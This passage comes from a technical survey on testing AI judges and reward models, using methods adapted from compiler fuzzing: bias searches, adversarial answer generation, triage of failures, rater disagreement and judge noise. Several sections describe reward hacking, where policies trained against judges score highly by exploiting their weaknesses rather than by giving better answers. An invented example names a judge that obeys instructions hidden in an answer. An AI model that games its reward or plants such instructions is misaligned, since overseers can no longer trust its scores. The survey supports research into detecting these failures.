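They used one reward model in both roles. Whenever an answer had the planted feature, they added a fixed amount to its score in the first role and subtracted the same amount in the second, then added random noise to both scores. This guaranteed that the two scorers disagreed about the feature. They tested whether the language model that proposes the first attributes would name the feature.

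The model could often name the feature even when the noise was much larger than the planted effect, which suggests that it was partly guessing. Openings, headers and lists are among the first things people would mention when comparing chatbot answers, so a model could name them without learning much from the scores. The researchers also conclude that some of the features it proposes do not separate high scores from low ones.

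The model's success depended heavily on how common the feature was in the sampled answers. It named the feature most often when some answers had it and others did not, and it could hardly propose a feature that none of them had. Each success rate is based on only ten trials, so the figures are imprecise.

Wang and colleagues infer that their search probably missed no obvious and pervasive bias in Skywork-V2-8B. That seems fair, but the test covers only the first step of the search. To test whether the search can find the kind of error it is most useful for, one could plant a bias towards something rare, such as triple spaces, and run all five rounds.

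### Letting the reward model steer the writing

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a method that builds wrongly scored answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To find a good answer with a low score, REFORM starts with a language model trained to write preferred answers. At each step, it adds whichever of the model's five most likely next tokens lowers the reward most, with an adjustment to keep the text fluent. To find a bad answer with a high score, it starts with a model trained on reversed preferences and adds the token that raises the reward most.

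A new version of an answer counts as a failure if the preferred answer's new version scores below the original rejected answer, or if the rejected answer's new version scores above the original preferred answer. Pathmanathan and Huang generated new versions for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly with the most confidence. They then added the failures to the original data and trained a new reward model from scratch.

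The researchers tested the new reward model by padding test answers with needless text and by repeating, misspelling or capitalising harmful words. On average, these changes lowered its accuracy less than the old model's, although capitalisation lowered it slightly more. Language models trained with the new reward model were about as good as those trained with the old one, or slightly better.

Accuracy on undisturbed pairs did not improve. It went from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each test set had 512 pairs, so these drops amount to about three and nine pairs and could easily be chance. Training the existing reward model further on only the new examples takes less compute, but it cut accuracy on the second dataset to 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Answers found by a search are unlike ordinary answers, and a reward model trained further on them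 alone seems to lose what it had learned about ordinary ones.

REFORM also missed many bad answers with high scores. It found more of them when allowed ten or more candidate tokens at each step, but the text became less readable. The method doesn't explain the failures it finds, so someone still has to work out what they have in common.

### Training a model against its judge

Reinforcement learning searches for answers that score well, so it can find a judge's weaknesses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this search to study judges that scored almost equally well on an ordinary test.

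The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the reference judge to score answers from 0 to 9. They then used these scores to train smaller judges based on Qwen3 models. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges also learned from the reference judge's written reasoning. The researchers then trained language models to get high scores from each small judge and had the reference judge score the models' answers.

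The table shows each small judge's agreement with the reference judge on 738 ordinary examples, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The last column describes how the reference judge scored the language models during training.

| Judge used in training | Agreement | Reference judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the reference's reasoning | 86.0 | Rise, then fall |
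| 4B, reasoning learned from the reference | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the reference | 89.3 | Keep rising |

The second and third judges had almost the same agreement score but led to opposite outcomes in training, so the ordinary test was a poor predictor of those outcomes.

The first two rows show familiar reward hacking. The small judge's scores approached the maximum while the reference judge's fell, so comparing the two judges exposed the problem. In the last two rows, both judges' scores rose, and a tester who compared them would have concluded that the language model was improving. When the researchers read outputs from one of these models, they found that its high scores came from exploiting weaknesses in the judges rather than from better answers. The reference judge still failed to detect the exploits after the researchers changed its instructions several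 times.

The outputs also did well on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a widely used benchmark, where GPT-4.1 preferred them to a Gemini model's answers about 90% of the time. That placed a small model, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, above several leading models of the time. Three judges shared the error, but they were hardly independent, because GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI and the small judge had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b. The second row of the table suggests that it matters whether a judge has learned to copy the reference's reasoning, because models trained against a judge that had not copied it got undeserved high scores only from that judge.

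Random testing would probably never have found this error. The reference judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps, then much faster. At 1,024 or more answers per step, the language model had written more than 700,000 answers before the faster rise began, adjusting to the judge's scores throughout. An error that affects one ordinary answer in a million has no visible effect on a judge's measured accuracy, but training can make that kind of answer the usual one. Such a search takes a lot of computation, though, and Liu and colleagues needed about 120 hours on several dozen processors for one run with a reasoning judge.

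Policy training finds errors that a particular model can reach, and a bias search can find others that might matter for the next model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may never learn to exploit some of the biases they found, because its normal writing is too far from them. For example, a model that never writes triple spaces can't discover that they raise its reward.

### The second scorer decides what counts as an error

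Each of these searches also relies on a second scorer to define success, so it can misjudge what it has found or steer away from an error. Bukharin and colleagues' search rewards a low score from the second reward model, so it avoids answers that both models overrate. The bias search likewise discards an attribute that the judge rewards as much as the reward model does. A comparison on random inputs also misses shared errors, but it doesn't steer away from them as these searches do.

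The definition of a bias also excludes rewards for attributes that don't affect the judge's preference. Ending a Python answer with "Hope this helps!" raised Skywork-V2-8B's score by about 0.9 points, but the judge preferred the versions with and without the phrase equally often, so this reward did not count as a bias. However, a 0.9-point difference corresponds to a predicted 71% preference for the version with the phrase, while the judge's verdicts suggest 50%. If people are as indifferent as the judge, the reward model's prediction is wrong, even though the phrase does no harm.

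REFORM uses no separate judge during the search. It treats an answer as good because it came from a model trained to write preferred answers, so the method depends on that model still writing them when the reward model steers it towards low scores. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check whether the answers stayed in their intended class, but they added the generated answers to the training data without human review. If the steering made some of those answers worse, they deserved their low scores, and the retraining trained the reward model to overrate them.

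A second scorer can also assess a behaviour directly instead of comparing pairs of answers. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviours that raised a reward model's score when added to an answer and lowered it when removed. A language model then helped pick out the ones that seemed to have little to do with quality. From 50 pairs of answers, they identified six such behaviours, including padding and needlessly formal wording. They added these behaviours to answers that people had rejected, and retrained reward models to keep ranking those answers below the preferred ones. This raised one reward model's score on a reward-hacking benchmark from 70.2 to 78.7, although the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2.

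Here the language model's judgment helps determine what counts as a bias, and that judgment can be disputed. One published example of a bias changes "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You should expect around 70% accuracy", and many readers would not call either version worse.

Checking the results of a search by hand takes less work than checking random answers because the search concentrates the errors. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs of their trained model and found that it consistently used the same strategy. They would have missed the strategy if they had read only the outputs on which the judges disagreed.

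## Sorting thousands of failures by their cause

Most large test runs produce a mixture of failures, which is harder to diagnose than a model that always exploits a judge in the same way. A few faults cause most of the failures, and many other faults appear only once or twice. To fix a judge, a developer needs at least one example of each fault, preferably without having to read every failure.

Compiler testers faced this problem first. In *Taming Compiler Fuzzers* (2013), Chen and colleagues studied the output of fuzzers, random test generators such as Csmith. Some bugs caused thousands of times more failures than others. In a small project, a developer can fix the first bug and run the tests again. But GCC had 2,403 open bugs in November 2012, with a median age of well over two years, and a fuzzer run every night keeps finding the same ones. Several industrial compiler developers stopped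 using Csmith while it was still finding bugs because sorting its output took too much time.

Sorting failures by cause is easy when every bug produces its own error message. Regehr notes in *Fuzzers Need Taming* that many bugs produce only a crash or a wrong result, which could have many causes. A judge's wrong verdict reveals just as little about its cause.

### Why a raw count misleads

Suppose a judge chooses the wrong answer in 1,000 preference pairs because of three faults. The numbers of failures are invented.

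| Fault | Failures | Chance that 20 random failures include none of these |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers longer answers | 940 | Almost 0% |
| Trusts invented sources | 50 | 35% |
| Obeys instructions hidden in an answer | 10 | 82% |

Fixing only the first fault cuts the count to 60, while fixing only the other two leaves 940 failures and looks like little progress. Yet the hidden instructions may matter most if developers use the judge's scores to train a language model, because the model could learn to put such an instruction in every answer.

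The number of failures also depends on the mix of tests. If the tests included half as many long wrong answers, the same judge would fail about 530 times instead of 1,000.

Language models' errors can be just as unevenly distributed. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) examined a Qwen model's mistakes in writing MLIR, a format that compilers use internally. Three of its 20 simple text filters matched 51.7% of the errors. One filter, which only detects three nonexistent operators, matched 35%.

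### Shrinking each failure

Chen and colleagues collected 3,799 programs that triggered failures in GCC 4.3.0 and 2,603 that triggered failures in SpiderMonkey 1.6, Firefox's JavaScript engine. These programs were often larger than 100 kilobytes, and most of their code was unrelated to the bug, so the researchers first shrank each one.

The standard method for shrinking a failing program is delta debugging. A tool deletes a chunk of the program and runs the test again. If the failure persists, the chunk stays out. Otherwise, the tool puts it back. When it cannot delete any more chunks of one size, it tries smaller ones. In *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs*, Regehr, Chen and colleagues (2012) added changes that simple deletion cannot make, such as removing an argument from a function and from every call to it. Their best tool produced programs on average more than 25 times smaller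 than those from the tool most compiler developers used.

After shrinking, the programs that crashed GCC averaged 128 bytes, those it compiled wrongly 243 bytes, and the JavaScript programs 68 bytes. The tools also replaced names and numbers with standard ones, which made many programs identical. Of the 2,501 crash cases, 1,797 were exact duplicates and could be removed. But only 23 of the 1,298 wrong-code cases were duplicates, so removing them barely reduced that set.

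Shrinking a program can introduce undefined behaviour, as it did with some of Csmith's programs. In an example from Regehr and colleagues, a program sets x to 2 and returns x + 1. If the shrinking tool deletes the line that sets x, two correct compilers may give different results.

Shrinking can also leave a valid program that triggers a different bug from the original. This happened in one GCC crash case and 15 wrong-code cases, but in 23% of the JavaScript cases. Chen and colleagues suspect that this is more likely when the software has many bugs.

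### Putting the most different failures first

The next step is to measure how different two failures are. One measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Another is the straight-line distance between the two failures' lists of feature counts, such as how often each symbol appears in the program or how often the compiler ran each of its functions.

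The researchers then put the failures in furthest-point-first order. At each step, the next failure x is the one that maximises

min d(x, q) over all failures q already in the list

where d is the distance. In other words, the method picks the failure least like anything the developer has already seen. Pei, Christi and colleagues, in *Taming a Fuzzer Using Delta Debugging Trails*, start the list with the two failures that are furthest apart.

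Here are five failures of the invented judge. In each, the judge preferred the wrong answer.

| Failure | Extra length of the wrong answer, in tens of words | Invented sources in the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 6 |
| E | 1 | 0 |

1. A and D are furthest apart, at √(10² + 6²) = 11.7, so they come first.
2. B is 1.0 from its nearest listed failure, A. C is 2.0 from A, and E is 6.1 from D. E has the largest of these distances and comes third.
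3. C is still 2.0 from A and B is still 1.0 from A, so C comes fourth and B last.

The order is A, D, E, C, B. Suppose E's wrong answer contains a ten-word instruction telling the judge to choose it. The first three failures then cover all three faults. Neither feature measures hidden instructions, but E still stands out because it has little in common with the others.

However, the ranking depends on the units. If the tester measures length in single words, B is 10 from A and E is 11.7 from D, so B ranks almost as high as E even though it is nearly a copy of A. Chen and colleagues weighted their features so that common ones counted for less.

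The developer can also treat a few examples of each known bug as already listed, so that failures resembling them appear late in the list.

A more obvious approach is to divide the failures into clusters and read one from each. Chen and colleagues tried this and missed at least 15 of GCC's 35 wrong-code bugs. They suspect that clustering works poorly for the many bugs that cause only one failure.

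### How patches revealed the true groups

To check the order, the researchers had to know which bug caused each failure. They looked for the change developers had later made to fix each bug and tried to apply it alone to the old version. If a failing program then behaved differently, that bug had caused its failure. Some fixes could not be isolated because they had changed tens of thousands of lines, so the researchers grouped the affected programs by the version in which they stopped failing, then inspected each one by hand.

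| Type of failure | Failing cases | After removing duplicates | Bugs | Speed-up in finding every bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC crashes | 2,501 | 704 | 11 | 32 times |
| GCC wrong code | 1,298 | 1,275 | 35 | 2.6 times |
| SpiderMonkey | 2,603 | 1,749 | 28 | 4.6 times |

The speed-up is relative to reading the shrunk cases in random order. A developer would see all 11 crash bugs after 15 cases instead of 491, but would see all the wrong-code bugs only after 460 instead of 1,204. Few people would read 460 cases, so the start of the list matters more. The first 15 JavaScript cases covered 11 bugs, compared with five in random order.

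These results are for the best of many distance measures, and the best one varied. Comparing text and error messages worked best for crashes and JavaScript bugs, while comparing the functions that the compiler ran worked best for wrong-code bugs. Holmes and Groce point out in *Causal Distance-Metric-Based Assistance for Debugging After Compiler Fuzzing* that a developer who doesn't yet know the bugs cannot tell which measure is best.

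Shrinking was essential. Without it, even the best measure required reading 2,276 of the 2,603 JavaScript cases to find every bug.

### What carries over to judges

A tester can shrink an example of a judge's failure by deleting sentences from the prompt and the two answers, as long as the judge keeps choosing the wrong answer. The tester also has to check that the chosen answer is still wrong. If its only flaw is one false sentence, deleting that sentence can make the judge's choice correct, much as deleting the line that set x made the compiler test meaningless. No program can reliably make this check for open-ended answers.

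The ordering can also be used for a judge's failures, because distances between texts are easy to compute. Checking whether it worked is difficult, because a judge has no patches that show which failures share a cause.

Holmes and Groce show that failures can sometimes be sorted by cause without the true fix. They made thousands of small changes to the compilers, such as deleting a statement or reversing a condition, and recorded which failures each change repaired. Two GCC failures shared a bug 68.5% of the time if one change repaired both and 19% of the time if it repaired only one of them, compared with 39% for any two failures.

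Some changes repaired almost every failure. One fixed 1,050 of the 1,117 GCC failures, apparently by turning off all optimisation, so it revealed little about their causes. Comparing failures by the full set of changes that repaired each one worked much better. Of the GCC failures that shared a bug with at least one other failure, 99.3% had the same bug as the failure with the most similar set of repairs.

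### Grouping by test or by text

The simplest way to group a judge's failures is by the metamorphic relation they broke. Dev and colleagues, for example, report their results by type of test. This takes little work and anyone can reproduce it, but it groups failures by symptom rather than cause. A preference for long answers can cause failures on both a length test and a paraphrase test, if the paraphrases are longer.

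The same test can also expose opposite faults. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model favoured long answers even when it could not tell which answer was correct, while several newer ones penalised long answers, probably because their developers had overcorrected. Grouping both faults as "length bias" would wrongly suggest that they have the same remedy.

Other researchers group failures by meaning, mostly for models that answer questions rather than for judges. *ProbeLLM* (2026) has a language model describe how each wrong answer differs from the right one. *ProbeLLM* then turns the question and this description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and looks for dense clusters. It treats isolated failures as noise, although in compiler testing these were often the only examples of a bug. According to the paper, one cluster may contain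 several kinds of error.

*FailureScope* (2026) groups tasks mainly by which of 18 models fail on them. Holmes and Groce's method is similar, but it uses small changes to one program instead of whole models. *FailureScope* divided 1,253 hard tasks into 25 groups, with a silhouette score of 0.119. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when items are much closer to their own group than to others, so these groups overlap a lot. A permutation test showed more structure than the models' overall failure rates would produce by chance, but the failures in each group could still have several causes.

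A language model can also create the categories itself. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) instructs the model to make the categories overlap as little as possible and to count a mistake about anatomy as a "Factual Error". A developer whose model lacks knowledge of anatomy would want a separate category for anatomy mistakes.

### When labels depend on the procedure

Real failures often fit more than one category. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had Claude Sonnet 5 look for types of error in 12 models' answers to mathematical problems in 11 languages. The types include collapse, in which a model notices a necessary detail and then drops or misuses it, and drift, in which a model starts correctly but makes a later mistake that spoils the rest.

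Half of the 1,546 failures showed signs of more than one type, and the procedure assigned each failure to the first type that matched. When Beesetty checked for drift before collapse, the most common type changed in 11 of the 12 models. Across all six possible orders of checking, the share of failures labelled as collapse ranged from 26% to 76%.

He also asked native speakers to check 179 of the answers. They agreed almost perfectly with Claude on which answers were correct (κ = 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but hardly at all on which failures were collapse (κ = 0.09). Two speakers of the same language agreed fairly well on collapse when both gave a clear verdict (κ = 0.66). The low agreement with Claude was mainly due to its instructions. When Claude received the same instructions as the speakers, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64.

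Some of the supposed collapses came from errors in the problem text rather than in the models' reasoning. The Bengali and Chinese versions of one problem were missing a necessary clause, so the models solved a different problem from the one in the answer key. Agreement between people is a useful check on a label, but the failures under that label may still have different causes.

### Changing the answer

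An explanation is more convincing if it predicts what happens when someone changes the answer. Wang and colleagues tested each proposed bias by adding it to answers, and He and colleagues also tested whether removing it lowered the score.

GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time. About 25% would pass by luck if each rewrite moved the score up or down at random and any movement in the right direction counted. Explanations from models that He and colleagues trained on the results of such tests passed 38% to 48% of the time. A plausible explanation of why a reward model preferred an answer is therefore more likely to fail at least one test than to pass both.

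*TRUE* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning errors by inserting a suspected cause into problems a model had solved and removing it from problems the model had failed.

This kind of test can help with failure C in the worked example, where the wrong answer is 100 words longer and cites two invented sources. The tester can shorten the answer in one version and remove the sources in another. If only shortening it corrects the verdict, length is the likelier cause. If either change alone corrects the verdict, the judge's error depended on both features, and C belongs in both groups.

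But such tests change only the answer, not the judge. A judge may prefer both long answers and answers with many headings because it rewards any sign of effort. The tests would find two biases, even though a single change to the judge might remove both.

### Changing the judge

Fein and colleagues came closer to patching a reward model. They recorded its internal activations, a list of numbers h, for long and short versions of correct answers. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p that represents length. Before the model computes its score, they replace h with

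h − (p · h)p

which removes the part of h that lies along p. In the older reward model, this cut the correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07. Across the five models they tested, average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

A tester could rerun every failure after such a change and group those that disappear. This requires access to the model's internals and works only for some faults. The same method reduced biases about uncertainty and answer position. But when Fein and colleagues tried it on sycophancy, they could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without side effects such as less agreement with correct ones.

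For any fault the tester has examples of, they can retrain the judge on one group of failures and check which others disappear. The paraphrase training by Wu and colleagues comes close to this experiment. On difficult chat questions, the reward model lost 6.6 points of accuracy to paraphrases before the training and 6.4 after, while its loss from other rewrites fell from 17.1 points to 8.9. This looks more like a general change in how the model scores answers, similar to turning off a compiler's optimisations, than the repair of one fault.

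A control is therefore necessary. He and colleagues retrained a reward model on data targeting six suspected biases, and its accuracy on the off-topic part of a reward-hacking benchmark rose from 47% to 74%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised accuracy to 69%, so most of the improvement had nothing to do with the six biases and isn't evidence that the off-topic failures shared a cause with them.

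Suppose the tester retrains one copy of the invented judge on some of its length failures and another copy on the same number of ordinary pairs. The table shows the share of other failures that remain after retraining, again with invented figures.

| Failures not used in training | After ordinary training | After training on length failures |
|---|---|---|
| Longer wrong answers | 90% | 15% |
| Wrong answers with more headings | 88% | 20% |
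| Wrong answers with invented sources | 55% | 53% |

Nearly half of the failures with invented sources disappear after either kind of training, so they probably don't share a cause with the length failures. The failures with headings probably do share that cause, unless the long answers used in training also had more headings. To rule that out, the tester would need to repeat the training with long answers that have no extra headings.

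## Where judges differ from compilers

Some parts of differential testing, including tracing failures to their causes, are harder for AI judges than for compilers. Csmith's tests relied on a written standard, one correct output per program, repeatable results and compilers that seldom made the same error. AI models often share errors, and judges meet the other three conditions only on some inputs.

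### When people disagree about the better answer

The C standard settles most disputes between compilers, but the nearest thing to a standard for open-ended answers is what people prefer, and people often prefer different answers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets that record each rater's opinion separately. MultiPref has about 10,000 preference pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. A pair counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

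The researchers read samples of these pairs to find out why the raters disagreed. The table shows the most common causes, and a pair could have more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Choice between two refusals | 20% | 0% |
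| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer had 356 words and the other 53. Two reward models could rank these answers differently without either being wrong.

A model's confidence does not show whether raters disagree about a pair of answers. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, which run from 1 to 5. The average gap between its scores for the two answers was 1.57 points where raters agreed, and 1.34 where some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. On MultiPref, an AI judge that was allowed to call a tie picked a winner in 76% of the strongly contested pairs and 73% of the agreed ones. Choosing the pairs on which two reward models differ most, as Luo and colleagues did, may therefore select many contested pairs.

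Some reward models predict a range of ratings for each answer instead of a single score. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. They measured how settled a pair is with

|μ(a) − μ(b)| − λ(σ(a) + σ(b))

where λ is a weight that they tuned on separate data. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the means are 3.5 and 3.1. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the result is 0.2. If both are 1.0, it is −0.6, so the pair looks more contested although the means are the same.

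This model ranked a contested pair as more contested than an agreed one 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, compared with 50% for guessing. A version that predicted the probability of each rating from 1 to 5 reached 65% on HelpSteer2. Ordinary reward models, for which the only available measure was the gap between two scores, reached between 40% and 49%. The new models are better but too inaccurate to replace human raters.

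A mean and a standard deviation also describe a divided group badly. If half the raters give an answer 1 and half give it 5, a normal distribution centred on 3 makes 3 the most likely rating, although nobody gave it. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a model to turn random noise into a reward, step by step. Repeating the process gives many rewards for one answer, and their distribution can have several peaks. The distributions had more peaks for answers on which people disagreed more. Two of the ten competitors in Luo and colleagues' experiment, QRM and URM, also predict distributions, but the competition used only one score per answer.

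### Separating a contested pair from an error

When two reward models disagree, a tester could first look for checkable claims in the answers. If one answer gives the wrong date for a battle, the tester can count the other as better, whichever one people prefer. If both answers are sound, the tester can ask several people to judge them independently, with ties allowed.

A small group of raters can all agree by chance on a pair that divides the wider population. If the population is evenly split, n raters will all choose the same answer with probability 2 × 0.5ⁿ, which is 25% for three raters, 12.5% for four and 0.8% for eight.

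The tester can also turn a contested pair into two tests with clear answers by adding the missing instruction to the prompt. The short answer should win if the question about necklaces ends with "Answer in under 60 words", and the long one should win if the question asks for a detailed guide to the factors involved. A reward model that prefers the long answer both times fails to follow the word limit, which is an error whatever length people prefer when the prompt doesn't specify one.

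A model's confidence can be wrong even when its ranking is not. If 20 raters split ten to ten and a Bradley-Terry model predicts that 95% of people prefer the first answer, its score misrepresents how divided people are.

### Verdicts that change between calls

A compiler normally produces the same code each time, and an ordinary reward model gives the same answer the same score. AI judges are less consistent, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each on identical inputs. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, the most consistent judge gave the same verdict all three times in 61.3% of cases.

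Taking the majority answer from three runs made the judges 1.2 to 2.5 points more accurate at spotting summaries that contradict their source. Turning off random sampling lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with the average single run. Haldar and Hockenmaier describe this as a trade-off between consistency and accuracy, but each drop was no larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs.

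Setting a judge's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero doesn't always make it consistent. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges at temperature zero through a cloud service and had each compare the same answers ten times. The table shows how often two runs gave different verdicts on the same comparison, on two benchmarks of open-ended requests.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
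|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

The changes were concentrated in a minority of comparisons. On Arena-Hard, Gemini changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of comparisons, and two runs on those comparisons disagreed about 40% of the time. Ayyagari suspects the cause is how cloud services group and route requests, but did not test this.

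For every judge, the noise largely cancelled out in the overall results, and no model's overall win or loss against the baseline changed between runs. Differential testing relies on individual verdicts, where noise does not cancel out. Over 1,000 Arena-Hard comparisons, two runs of Gemini would differ on about 49. If Gemini and a second, equally noisy judge differed on 100, noise could account for about half. A tester should therefore measure how often each judge's verdicts change between runs before comparing it with another judge.

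### How large a difference has to be

Scoring the same answer repeatedly shows a tester which score differences are too small to call failures. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models score each answer 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10. The scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60, so a single score has a 95% margin of error of 1.2 points.

A metamorphic test compares two scores, and both are noisy. If the judge scores each version k times and the tester averages the results, the threshold for the difference is

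z × 0.60 × √(2/k)

where z is 1.96 for a 5% chance of a false alarm per test and 3.29 for a 0.1% chance.

| Calls per version | Threshold at 5% | Threshold at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 points | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 0.7 points | 1.2 points |
| 20 | 0.4 points | 0.6 points |

If one call gives the original answer 8 and another gives a paraphrase 7, the difference is within the noise. An average drop of 1.0 over five calls passes the 5% significance threshold but not the 0.1% threshold. The stricter threshold suits large test runs, because 1,000 tests with no real change would produce about 50 false alarms at 5% and about one at 0.1%.

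The 0.60 figure is specific to those two judges and 29 questions, so a tester should measure the noise again for each judge. Small differences take many calls to detect. In Yagubyan's experiment, the average gap between two competing answers was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and even a gap of 0.36 passes the 5% threshold only with at least 22 calls per answer. Narrow gaps may be common, since *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that the ratings of 12 judges bunched near the top of the scale.

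For judges that choose between two answers, the tester can compare how often each verdict occurs. Suppose a judge picks A in nine of ten calls before a rewrite and in six of ten afterwards. Fisher's exact test gives a probability of 0.30 that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. If the judge picks A in three of ten calls afterwards, the probability is 0.02.

To save money, the tester can repeat only the tests that fail on the first call, but this misses failures that don't appear on that call. Ludwick and Hsiao ran each judge once per input when searching for faults, so some of the broken relations they counted may be noise that exceeded their tolerance. However, noise can itself be a fault, because a judge that keeps changing its verdict on a pair with a clear winner is wrong part of the time.

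### Who decides which side is right

The table compares the adjudicators in seven of the experiments.

| Experiment | Who or what decided | What the adjudicator could get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Csmith's compiler tests | Majority vote, then a manual check | Errors that all the compilers share, and unclear passages in the standard |
| Knight and Leveson's 27 programs | A trusted "gold" program | Faults that the gold program shares with the others |
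| Luo and colleagues' reward model competition | Claude Sonnet 4, with no ties allowed | Treating a difference in taste as an error |
| Ludwick and Hsiao's generated tests | Majority of three GPT-5.2 answers | Invalid tests that GPT-5.2 consistently accepts |
| Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy's search for biases | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Biases that it shares with the reward model |
| Gorbett and colleagues' true and false claims | Existing labels | Claims with a wrong label |
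| Rao and Callison-Burch's essays and dialogues | Human ratings | Raters' habits that are not in the written criteria |

In the compiler tests, the compiler's developers could dispute a report by citing the standard. With AI adjudicators, the verdict is usually final.

Random mistakes by the adjudicator make two models look more alike. Suppose reward model X is wrong in a share w of its disputes with Y, and the adjudicator picks the wrong side in a share e of them. The share counted against X is then

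w(1 − e) + (1 − w)e

If w is 25% and e is 5%, the count is 27.5%. If e is 20%, the count is 35%. More mistakes bring the count closer to 50%, but X still ranks ahead as long as e is below 50%. A consistent preference for one style is more harmful because it can reverse the ranking.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their adjudicator may have stylistic preferences and suggest using several judges. But Rao and Callison-Burch found that the median verdict of three AI judges never clearly beat the most accurate single judge, and on one set of essays it trailed by 12.8 points. This comparison favours the single judge, because they picked it using the same data. Still, a panel of four was also right on none of the 84 confident errors they had selected, taking the lower verdict when the panel split evenly.

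### Tasks with known answers

A partial oracle gives the right answer for some inputs but not all. The simplest kind is a program that checks the result of a task. Frick and colleagues' benchmark includes many answers that can be checked this way, so a tester can tell whether a reward model is wrong even when every other model agrees with it.

Such tasks also show whether a judge more often accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones. *SLMJury* (2026) found that in 60% to 65% of their errors, its three best judges accepted a wrong answer. In some of the others, they rejected mathematical solutions that used unusual notation but that an algebra program had recognised as correct.

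A judge may reject a flawed solution for a bad reason, so checking only its final verdict can overstate its ability. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with five datasets of long solutions in which experts marked the specific mistakes. The datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language. The researchers asked models to insert some of the mistakes, and people then reviewed and sometimes rewrote the results. A tester can ask a judge to explain its verdict and check whether it found the marked mistake. However, the collection focuses on mistakes serious enough to make the final conclusion wrong, so a judge that finds them may still miss smaller ones.

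Testers can also plant flaws in open-ended work, for example by changing a date in a good essay and checking that the score falls. This tests whether the judge detects false statements, but not whether it can distinguish a moving essay from a dull one.

Zhang and colleagues' list of causes suggests that partial oracles miss a lot. Errors played a part in only 14% of the disagreements sampled from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2, and even a perfect error checker could not have helped with most of the others. A reward model can also do well on checkable tasks but poorly elsewhere. The one that came last in Luo and colleagues' competition was among the best at telling right answers from wrong ones on RM-Bench.

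### Repairs that cause new errors

The LLVM bug that confused −3 with a huge positive number was in a single check, so developers could fix it without changing the rest of the compiler. A patch can still break something else, but developers can rerun old tests with known answers.

Retraining a reward model changes many parameters at once. When Luo and colleagues retrained one on disputed pairs, it improved at mathematics but got worse at recognising answers that stay on topic.

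*BiasReducer* (2026) describes something closer to a patch. The reward models it repairs compute the score as

r = w · h + b

where h is the list of numbers that the model derives from the prompt and answer, w is a list of weights, and b is a constant. The method replaces w with new weights w′ and changes nothing else. Even so, each answer's score changes by (w′ − w) · h, so a small edit can affect answers to any prompt.

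In this invented example, h has two entries, one for length and one for signs of accuracy, with original weights of 0.5 and 1. The repair sets the length weight to zero.

| Answers | h | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | (1, 2) | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Padded and wrong | (4, 1) | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Complete explanation | (4, 2) | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Explanation with a step missing | (1, 2.2) | 2.7 | 2.2 |

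In the first pair, the repair moves the correct answer into first place. In the second, it moves the incomplete explanation above the complete one, because length had been a useful sign of completeness.

Fein and colleagues' method for removing a length bias has the same effect as editing the weights if it is applied just before this final step. Removing the part of h along a direction p gives w · (h − (p · h)p), which equals (w − (p · w)p) · h. The method can therefore cause new errors in the same way, although their reward models lost little accuracy on average.

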